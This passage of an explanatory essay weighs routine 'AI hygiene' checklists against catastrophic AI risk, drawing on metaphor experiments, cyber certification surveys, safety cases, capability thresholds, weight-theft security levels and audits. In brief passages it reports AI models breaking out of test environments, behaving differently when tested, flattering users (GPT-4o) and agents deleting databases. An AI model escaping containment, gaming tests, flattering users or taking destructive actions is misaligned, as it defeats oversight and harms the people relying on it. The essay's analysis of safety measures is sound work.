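The aviation comparison is strong for AI failures that resemble air crashes, because after even a terrible crash, investigators can study the wreckage and the industry can apply what they learn. Kasirzadeh accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges. Of these, incremental learning handles irreversible failure worst.

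In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to think there will be time to learn. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. They also describe how regulators added new limits on trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part.

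For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. They restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

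Slow adoption gives people less protection from failures that begin inside an AI company. The break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, although Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Slow adoption also gives less protection from a person who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon, because that person doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise.

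Critics of Achiam's view say that engineers can make a bridge safe because they can write down exactly what it must do and under what loads. But an AI system that could found and run a new kind of company would be valuable because nobody could write down its decisions in advance. Achiam has called for detailed specifications, hundreds of pages long, of how AI systems should behave. The critics reply that a system following the letter of such a document will find loopholes, and that one following its spirit would do as well with a single instruction not to do bad things. A written rule also has no effect unless the model follows it, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

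Some partial measures are useful despite this objection. Carmakers test brakes even though they can't predict how cars will change cities. Similarly, a developer can deny an agent access to a bank account without knowing what the agent will do. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a collection of such measures would make a highly capable system safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes a related distinction in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and adding a defence against each one. Security mindset means looking for a design that stays safe even against attacks nobody imagined, because its safety rests on very few assumptions. To protect a file of passwords, for example, an ordinarily paranoid engineer might hide the file and restrict access to it. A better design stores only a scrambled form of each password,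 which the computer can use to check logins but which is hard to unscramble, so a thief gains little from stealing the file.

Yudkowsky's distinction between ordinary paranoia and security mindset matters more if the system might work against the safeguards. At least one AI model seems to behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a bridge under inspection. But security mindset is hard to turn into a routine, and no one has yet found a design for advanced AI whose safety rests on a few well-understood assumptions, so developers will have to rely partly on ordinary paranoia until someone does.

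The two sides disagree less about routine practices than it appears. The engineering that Achiam and Kasirzadeh admire includes studying hazards and investigating failures, which is much more demanding than hygiene. Many critics would like AI companies to meet the standards of aerospace engineers, which they consider the minimum for a system that has to work the first time. They mainly object that AI companies don't understand their systems well enough to meet those standards and don't seem willing to wait until they do. The main disagreement is about whether the worst failures will give enough warning for people to learn from them.

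### When small harms add up

All five reasons assume that a catastrophe would be a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security breaches and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

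Routine practices could do much more good in that case. Suppose a society can cope with at most 100 serious AI incidents in a decade, and the expected number is 120. If the incidents are independent, the chance of exceeding the limit is over 95%. If hygiene prevents 30% of them, the expected number falls to 84 and the chance falls to about 4%. In this example, a moderate reduction in ordinary failures prevents nearly all the catastrophes, even if none of the practices would help against a sudden takeover.

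The limit of 100 is invented, and a real society wouldn't have such a sharp one. Incidents also tend to cluster when many organisations use the same model, which would reduce the benefit. But if accumulative risk is a large part of the total, it is a mistake to dismiss access controls and incident reports as a distraction from catastrophic risk.

Hygiene would still miss some harms that add up across organisations. Inspectors examine one organisation at a time, so they could find an acceptable number of incidents at each of 1,000 organisations even if the total was more than society could cope with. Other harms involve no failure. A persuasive chatbot that did what a political campaign paid for would damage public trust even if the campaign's staff followed every security practice.

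## Does the hygiene framing make organisations careful or complacent?

A company that completes a hygiene programme might conclude that it has dealt with AI risk, or it might learn enough to worry about what the programme leaves out. Experiments on metaphor suggest that the word "hygiene" has little effect by itself, and a British survey of certified organisations shows no obvious complacency. There is better evidence that routine safety work can reassure people even when it has almost no chance of finding the danger.

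### Does a metaphor change what people decide?

The best-known experiments on how metaphors affect policy choices are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same crime figures. Among the "beast" readers, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The rest mostly wanted reforms such as better schools. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer.

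Changing a single word in the report had nearly the same effect (71% against 54%). The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out. Given a choice of topics to investigate, 40% of "beast" readers picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of "virus" readers. If "hygiene" worked in the same way, directors might ask how many staff had finished their AI training but not whether anyone could shut the system down. But the metaphor had no effect on readers' choice of topic when it came at the end of the report instead of the beginning.

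Later experiments found smaller effects or none. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people ranked a fixed list of measures, and enforcement came first for 42% of those who read about crime as a "beast" and 31% of those who read about it as a "virus". *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". None of its four experiments, the largest with 1,026 people, detected an effect of the metaphor. In the two that also asked for people's views beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

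Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on how one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. Americans had rated these programmes as closer to enforcement in 2011, but as closer to social reform by 2014. The researchers combined new data with data from Steen's largest experiment. After they reclassified this answer, 34% of "beast" readers and 30% of "virus" readers chose enforcement. Under the old classification, "virus" readers chose enforcement more often. A new experiment without the disputed answer is more convincing, with 61% of "beast" readers choosing enforcement against 53% of "virus" readers, less than half the original gap.

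*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) also had ambiguous results. It found the effect among 115 people, but only after excluding the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When Christmann and Göhring counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

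### The word and the idea behind it

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, people who saw a metaphor leaned 0.11 standard deviations further in its direction than people who saw a neutral version. If opinions follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the metaphor leaned further in its direction than about 54% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. This average excludes the 2011 crime experiments because they had no neutral version.

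The average covers two kinds of framing. Some studies changed the words, for example by describing politics with terms such as "battle" and "attack". Others changed the underlying idea, as when a news story presents an election as a contest of strategy without military language. Changing the words had an effect of only 0.04, compared with 0.22 for changing the idea.

Calling a programme "AI hygiene" changes only a word, but a company that designs it as a list of routine tasks with a certificate at the end changes the idea behind it, whatever the name. If these results apply to companies, renaming a hygiene programme would therefore achieve very little, and how the programme works would matter more. It is far from certain that they do apply, because the studies concerned political opinions. Brugman and colleagues found no significant effect on what people intended to do, and none of the studies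 measured actual political behaviour.

Nobody seems to have tested how the word "hygiene" itself affects managers' decisions, although the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give managers the same list of AI precautions under the heading "AI hygiene", under another heading, or with no heading. They could then ask the managers to divide a budget between those precautions and preparing for a failure that the list doesn't cover.

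### What certified organisations say

The closest evidence from real organisations is DSIT's 2024 evaluation of Cyber Essentials, which covered attitudes as well as the scheme's technical effect. It surveyed 606 organisations that held the certificate or had let it lapse, and 516 that had never held one.

The certified organisations did not sound complacent. About 76% said they had taken preventive measures beyond the five controls, such as paying testers to try to break in. They rated their concern about a cyber attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified, and expected an attack to do more financial, legal and reputational damage. Some told interviewers that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

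Other answers are less encouraging. About 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected in an attack, and 53% had no other outside assurance of their security. An organisation that passes a basic check, feels protected and asks nobody else to look could easily miss a serious weakness.

There is little sign, though, that the certificate discourages other checks. Among organisations that had never been certified, 72% used no other security scheme or standard, so they seem to have had even less outside scrutiny. The evaluators suspected overconfidence mainly in this group, which felt about as well informed and confident as the certified one. They also thought overconfidence might explain why certified organisations believed they would have adopted the controls anyway.

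None of this shows that certification caused the difference in concern. As with the insurance figures, the organisations chose whether to get certified, and an attack may both lead an organisation to get certified and make its directors more worried. Even those that joined to win a government contract may have more reason than most to worry about attackers. The respondents gave the scheme much of the credit, but they had to guess how they would have behaved without it. A better study would survey firms before and after a contract first required the certificate, and compare them with similar firms that never faced the requirement.

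One smaller result favours hygiene, because it shows that organisations with a more elaborate security programme can still lack basic controls. The survey included 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but had no Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls.

### Checks that can't find the danger

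*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), by safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander, describes how safety activities can create unwarranted confidence, a problem they call probative blindness. A check is probative, meaning it provides real evidence, only if a dangerous system is less likely to pass it than a safe one.

Suppose one AI system in ten has a dangerous flaw, and 99% of safe systems pass a check. If 95% of dangerous systems also pass, a system that passes still has a 9.6% chance of being dangerous, barely below the original 10%. If only 20% of dangerous systems pass, the chance falls to 2.2%. Both checks produce the same certificate, so a director who sees only the certificate can't tell which check was used. OpenAI's tests of its flattering GPT-4o update were like the first check, weak at detecting flattery because none of them measured it.

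The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is an example of complacency. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the disaster.

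Replacing hygiene with something more sophisticated doesn't remove the problem of complacency. A safety case is a structured argument that is supposed to be much more demanding than a checklist, but it can also become routine if everyone already believes its conclusion.

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and David Provan, 2019) explains why organisations continue such activities. "Safety work" is whatever people do for the sake of safety, while "the safety of work" is whether anyone gets hurt. Some safety work directly changes physical conditions, such as fitting a guard to a machine. Other safety work shows staff that the company cares, satisfies clients and regulators, or keeps internal procedures running. This second kind can do all these things well without preventing a single accident, so a company has reasons to keep it either way.

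One example is the "Take 5" card, which many construction workers fill in before a task to record its hazards. It is about as pure a hygiene practice as handwashing. In *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), Jop Havinga, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire and Rae studied a large construction project where the cards were compulsory in some periods, optional in others and banned in the rest. They found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more careful or taught them about hazards. Workers who defended the cards tended to think they were useful to other people.

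That study relied on interviews and observation, and one project is far too small to show an effect on deaths. But the researchers did find that the cards were useful as a record that could protect people from blame after an accident. An AI company's training certificates and signed policies could serve the same purpose. The number of completed cards is an even weaker measure of safety than the injury figures that reassured BP before the Texas City explosion, because those figures at least counted real injuries.

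### When nothing goes wrong

People may also stop taking precautions because nothing bad has happened. One anecdote comes from someone whose wife worked with COVID-19 in a high-containment laboratory. Staff trained for about a month and had to pass an exam to enter. Even so, they put off replacing filters and batteries in their protective suits, and often stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. Her spouse thought a long period without accidents had made the staff overconfident.

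In another anecdotal account of laboratory work, the rules were more to blame. Staff thought some were stricter than necessary, such as having to wash for a full 15 minutes after getting something on their hands, and came to see them as a way for the institution to protect itself. If that is right, adding precautions to a list can weaken the ones that matter, because staff stop distinguishing them from the rest.

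We can't tell from two second-hand stories how common either problem is, but the mistake in the first is easy to make. Suppose that neglecting a filter raises the chance of an infection from one in 10,000 per shift to one in 1,000. Staff who neglect it for 200 shifts have an 82% chance of seeing no infection, compared with 98% if they had replaced it. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that neglect raised the risk this much or not at all should, after 200 shifts without an infection, still put the chance that it raised the risk at about 45%.

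People who neglect a precaution against a common failure soon learn from experience that it was a mistake. If the failure is rare and severe, they can neglect a vital precaution for years, and each day without an incident seems to confirm that they were right.

### Why people may listen to hygiene advice

Hygiene still has advantages as a way to talk about AI risk. People understand it immediately, and it gives them steps they can take this week. It also doesn't require them to agree about catastrophe. A manager who thinks human extinction from AI is science fiction and one who is deeply worried about it can both see why an agent shouldn't have the payroll password.

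Some evidence suggests that people respond more to nearer harms than to extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups.

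The researchers work for campaigning and advocacy organisations, and they want the public to demand stronger regulation of AI, including its catastrophic risks. They need messages that work, so they have a reason to test them honestly, but they also wrote the messages and chose the themes. The method measures only which messages people prefer to others, not whether anyone would sign a petition, let alone change how a company uses AI. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

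Severity alone doesn't seem to put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, better than those about inequality or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that international tensions raised the score, but people may also find a weapon easier to picture than a superintelligent machine. If so, an organisation could describe a particular severe failure, such as a model helping someone to make a virus, and say who is supposed to stop it, instead of talking only about hygiene or vaguely about the end of the world.

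The campaigners' strategy also depends on concern about jobs and children leading to support for measures against AI risk in general, which the message test didn't examine. Supporters of hygiene could similarly argue that companies which start with backups and access controls will go on to harder problems. The 76% of certified organisations that took further steps are weak evidence for this. But a company might also stop once it has finished its list, and people might demand protection only for jobs and children.

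### When "safety" covers everything

A company can also lose sight of severe failures because "safety" now covers so much else. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from the usual engineering definition, in which a safe system is free from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, injury or severe psychological damage. In discussions of AI, it now also includes milder effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

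This widening could make complacency easier. Suppose a company reports its average result on 20 safety measures, 19 of them about offensive language, user wellbeing and other everyday problems. It could fail the one about biological weapons and still report 95%. The report would be accurate, and the company's work on the other 19 might be excellent.

However, Fearnley and Habli describe a second expansion of the word "safety", towards new kinds of harm as well as milder ones, which has brought in both social injustice and human extinction. This weakens the complaint that wellbeing has diluted "safety", because existential risk was also a late addition to the engineers' definition. Milder harms can also be serious for vulnerable people, and a chatbot that makes depressed users worse deserves attention even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

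Fearnley and Habli think the expansion encourages developers to consider more of the ways AI can hurt people, but that it has also divided researchers and could make "safety" too vague to be useful. They don't say whether it is good or bad overall, but they want people to state which harms they mean. A hygiene programme could do this simply by printing on its certificate which failures its checks were designed to find and which they would probably miss.

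## How can one tell which AI risks a checklist will reduce, and what do the others need?

Someone has to work out which failures a company's checks would find before the company can list them on a certificate. Taken together, the evidence from computer security, medicine and heavy industry suggests six questions to ask about each risk. These questions are not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether companies that ask them have fewer accidents.

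1. Do people know what causes the failure? They needn't know much. Semmelweis knew only that doctors were carrying something on their hands, and that was enough to choose a precaution.
2. Does the failure happen often enough to measure? Intensive care units in Michigan could see within months that infections had fallen. A hospital that operates on the wrong side once in five years can't learn much from its own record.
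3. Does the practice act on the route by which the harm arises? Disinfecting handrails did little against a virus that spread through the air.
4. Do copies fail independently? Clerks usually do, but copies of one AI model may all fail together.
5. Can anyone undo the harm? If so, a company can afford to learn from experience that a precaution doesn't work.
6. Does an opponent, or the system itself, adapt to the check? A burglar who finds the door locked may try a window.

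A practice that acts on the wrong route is useless, however favourable the other answers are. A practice may also work much less well than its record suggests if copies fail together or an opponent adapts. If the cause is unknown and failures are rare, nobody can be sure the practice works at all. Reversibility determines how serious a mistake is, so it matters less when the harm is small.

### From a leaked record to a deleted database

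The table gives rough answers for six AI risks. A "yes" in any column favours a checklist.

| Risk | Known cause | Often enough to measure | Practice acts on the route | Copies fail independently | Harm is reversible | Nobody adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked customer record | yes | yes | yes | mostly | no | mostly |
| Deleted database | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes, if the backup works | mostly |
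| Theft of model weights by a criminal | yes | partly | mostly | no | no | partly |
| Theft of model weights by a state | partly | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Help with a biological weapon | partly | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Loss of control | no | no | partly | no | no | unclear |

An employee who pastes a customer's record into a free chatbot is making a familiar mistake, and software that blocks such data from leaving the company can stop it. The company can't get a leaked record back, but the harm falls on one customer. The risk is greater and harder to control if the company gives its own chatbot access to the whole customer database, because one flaw could then expose thousands of records to attackers who keep rewording their requests until one works.

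Routine practice is better suited to preventing a coding agent from deleting a database. Deletions may be rare at any one company, but a developer can run the agent on a disposable copy 10,000 times and count them. Withholding the live database's password from the agent prevents the deletion. Backups can fail, as Maersk discovered during the NotPetya attack, so an inspector should watch someone restore one instead of just confirming that it exists.

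### Who is stealing the model?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer can't take them back.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised crime and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

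A rough calculation shows why the same precautions can be enough against one thief and inadequate against another. Suppose a company blocks each of the 38 routes with 99% reliability, and the routes are independent. A criminal who tries two of them has about a 2% chance of getting in. A state that tries all 38 has a chance of

1 − 0.99^38 ≈ 32%

Limiting the state's chance of success to 2% as well would require each route to have no more than about a one in 1,900 chance of failing. Real routes differ in strength, and a bribed employee may open several at once.

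A criminal who wants money can give up and rob somebody else, but a state that wants one particular model has a reason to keep trying, perhaps by recruiting insiders or using unpublished security flaws.

Installing updates promptly and requiring a second login check probably stop most criminals who are looking for an easy target. These measures do much less against an insider, who already has a working login.

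*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) presents the first revision of requirements for RAND's highest security level, meant for data centres that could plausibly withstand attacks by the most capable states. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to the research ideas behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal them. Some of these ideas are short enough to pass on in a brief conversation, so securing the servers won't protect them.

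Companies also seem to be fixing some basic weaknesses. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, but expected companies to increasingly confine them to data centres. A standard for level 5 doesn't show that any company meets it.

### Weapons and loss of control

Someone who wants a biological weapon can reword a request when a model refuses it. A filter targets the requests through which a model could help, and a developer can count how many test requests get past it, so routine testing does some good. But the count leaves out wordings that nobody has tried, and a wording that works on one copy of the model will probably work on all of them.

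*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, has described rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. The committee also warns that "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, are difficult to control once released. Users can run such a model without the developer's filter.

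Loss of control is the risk that a checklist is least likely to reduce, though one still helps with some of its milder forms. A configuration check should prevent further break-ins like those Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, but nobody knows whether a permanent loss of control would begin that way. It is also unclear how much models adapt to tests, because OpenAI's models and Fable 5.2 responded differently when told they were being tested.

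Companies facing these risks should still do the basics. A state will use an old flaw if it finds one, and fixing it at least makes the theft harder. But a company that has completed the checklist can't infer that the remaining risk is small.

### Arguing that a system is safe

When past failures can't show that a system is safe, its developer needs another kind of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

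A safety case makes failures rarer or less severe only by changing decisions. If a reviewer finds a flaw in the argument, the company may cancel a training run, which makes failures rarer, or add a barrier, which makes them less severe.

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case for a training run should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague outside the group that wrote the case then writes a "dissent report" looking for weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any of them can veto the run.

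Training must also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule is close to hygiene, because it is standard and an inspector can test it by raising a false alarm. The dissent report is much harder to inspect, since its value depends on how well the dissenter understands the system and how free they feel to criticise it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

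Safety cases for AI are at an early stage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an appraisal that draws on older industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, calls the debate about them "nascent". There is at least one worked example, which a developer describes in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The developer says that reviewers disagreed with some details of its report but agreed that it had shown the risk to be very low. It has promised similar reports for all its future models that advance the frontier. The speaker also said that an idea from the team's earlier writing was currently "not that workable".

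Later reports will probably be harder to write, because it is easier to show that a model can't do something dangerous than to show that it could but won't.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company promises to act, for example by adding safeguards or stopping development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. All the policies in METR's original 2024 survey used capability thresholds.

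Requiring a company to stop when a model reaches a threshold reduces the frequency of failures, because the company doesn't build or use the more dangerous model. How much this helps depends on the tests and the company's willingness to stop. If the tests detect a dangerous ability 80% of the time, and the company stops in half of those cases, it avoids only 40% of the dangerous models it would otherwise have built.

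OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes pause training. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber attacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. But the pause also followed the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

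One company's threshold has a limited effect on the total risk. If six companies were equally likely to cause a disaster and only one stopped, the risk would fall by at most a sixth, and by less if the others sped up to take its customers. OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all the leading companies would share, starting with a check on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass.

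In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes letting governments block dangerous models, including ones that a company is only training or using internally. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that governments should have this power. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he says disputes over which models to block seem unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them. He would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which an auditor could at least measure.

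Britain has neither an agreed threshold nor the power to enforce one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists both among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety.

### Limiting how far the harm spreads

Barriers most directly reduce the severity of failures, because they can stop a failure that nobody predicted from growing. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes layers of protection at each stage of a model's life. Researchers keep the model in a sealed environment, staff monitor it closely when the company uses it internally, and further safeguards protect against misuse after release.

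The early layers have become more important. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging during development. A filter that a company adds at release can't stop a model from breaking out of a test months earlier. The institute plans to develop better practices with the industry but isn't seeking to make them compulsory.

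Safeguards that share a flaw can fail together, so some of the most valuable barriers against biological weapons are outside AI companies. A supplier's checks on customers may stop an attacker even if every AI safeguard has failed, and a vaccine can limit an outbreak wherever the attacker got the instructions.

Companies can also keep the ability to undo a mistake. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so it needs much stronger evidence of safety before the release.

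### Letting outsiders look

An independent examiner reduces risk by finding problems that the company missed or preferred not to see. In the earlier example, one system in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a system that passes the company's better check still has a 2.2% chance of being dangerous. If an outside examiner then runs an equally good check whose errors are independent of the first check's, that chance falls to about 0.45%. If the examiner only confirms that the company did its own check, the chance stays at 2.2%.

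In December 2026 the White House announced that six companies had until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

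The December deadline is a simple checklist item. On 1 January, anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor. That check won't show which records the auditor may see, or what happens if the auditor thinks a model is unsafe.

Britain's experience shows why access matters. The AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason not to annoy them.

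Amodei proposes requiring companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators voluntarily. An evaluator inside the company can ask for records that the company did not choose to show, but the company can end a voluntary arrangement.

### Does slower development help?

Slowing down gives people time to improve barriers before a dangerous model exists, and gives the rest of society time to prepare for failures that get past them. It could make failures less frequent and less severe, but only if people use the time well.

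Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security for its weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

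The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The table compares this delay with two kinds of slowdown that could last longer. One is a waiting period before a company may use each new model for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the other, a cap on the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable.

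| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself | about 1 year |

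These figures come from one group's models and are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day waiting period as an experiment, but the estimate assumes it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

Amodei and the forecasters could both be right about the six weeks. A company can lose customers by starting a new model late, but its other research continues, so dangerous abilities arrive almost as soon. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic wanted to achieve. If Anthropic uses the time to close a route a state could have used to steal the weights, the benefit could be large even though the delay to capabilities is tiny.

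Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to suggest that companies could reduce risk without slowing capability research by shifting computing power from customer use to safety research. In the model, this lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

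The model's starting probabilities and the rate at which computing power produces useful safety research are both assumptions. The model also limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it can't show what a pause of many years would achieve. If safety research depends mainly on people having time to understand unexpected results, more computing power will help less than the model implies.

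Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years, which would take an agreement with China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to build powerful AI safely, and nobody has good evidence on that.

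### Can these measures become checklists too?

The main objection to all these measures is that companies can turn them into empty routines. People treated the Nimrod's safety case as paperwork, and Faisal already describes the White House schedule as "a dated checklist".

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks leading AI companies need the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

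The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, two employees emailed executives to warn that security was inadequate. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. An inspector who checked only whether staff could report concerns to senior managers would have found that they could and had done so.

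OpenAI's new guidelines seem well designed for this problem, since they require someone to disagree and give several people a veto. Whether they work will depend on how safe people feel using them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three dismissed OpenAI safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. They acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, and as dismissed employees they are hardly neutral sources. Still, an employee who fears for their job is likely to write a milder dissent report.

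The objection is a better reason to test these measures than to do without them. A company could give its auditors a model with a planted flaw to see whether they find it. It could also raise a false alert at three in the morning and time the response, or publish how many dissent reports had changed a training plan. These results would be much better evidence than a list of the company's procedures, although auditors who find every planted flaw may still miss one that nobody thought to plant.
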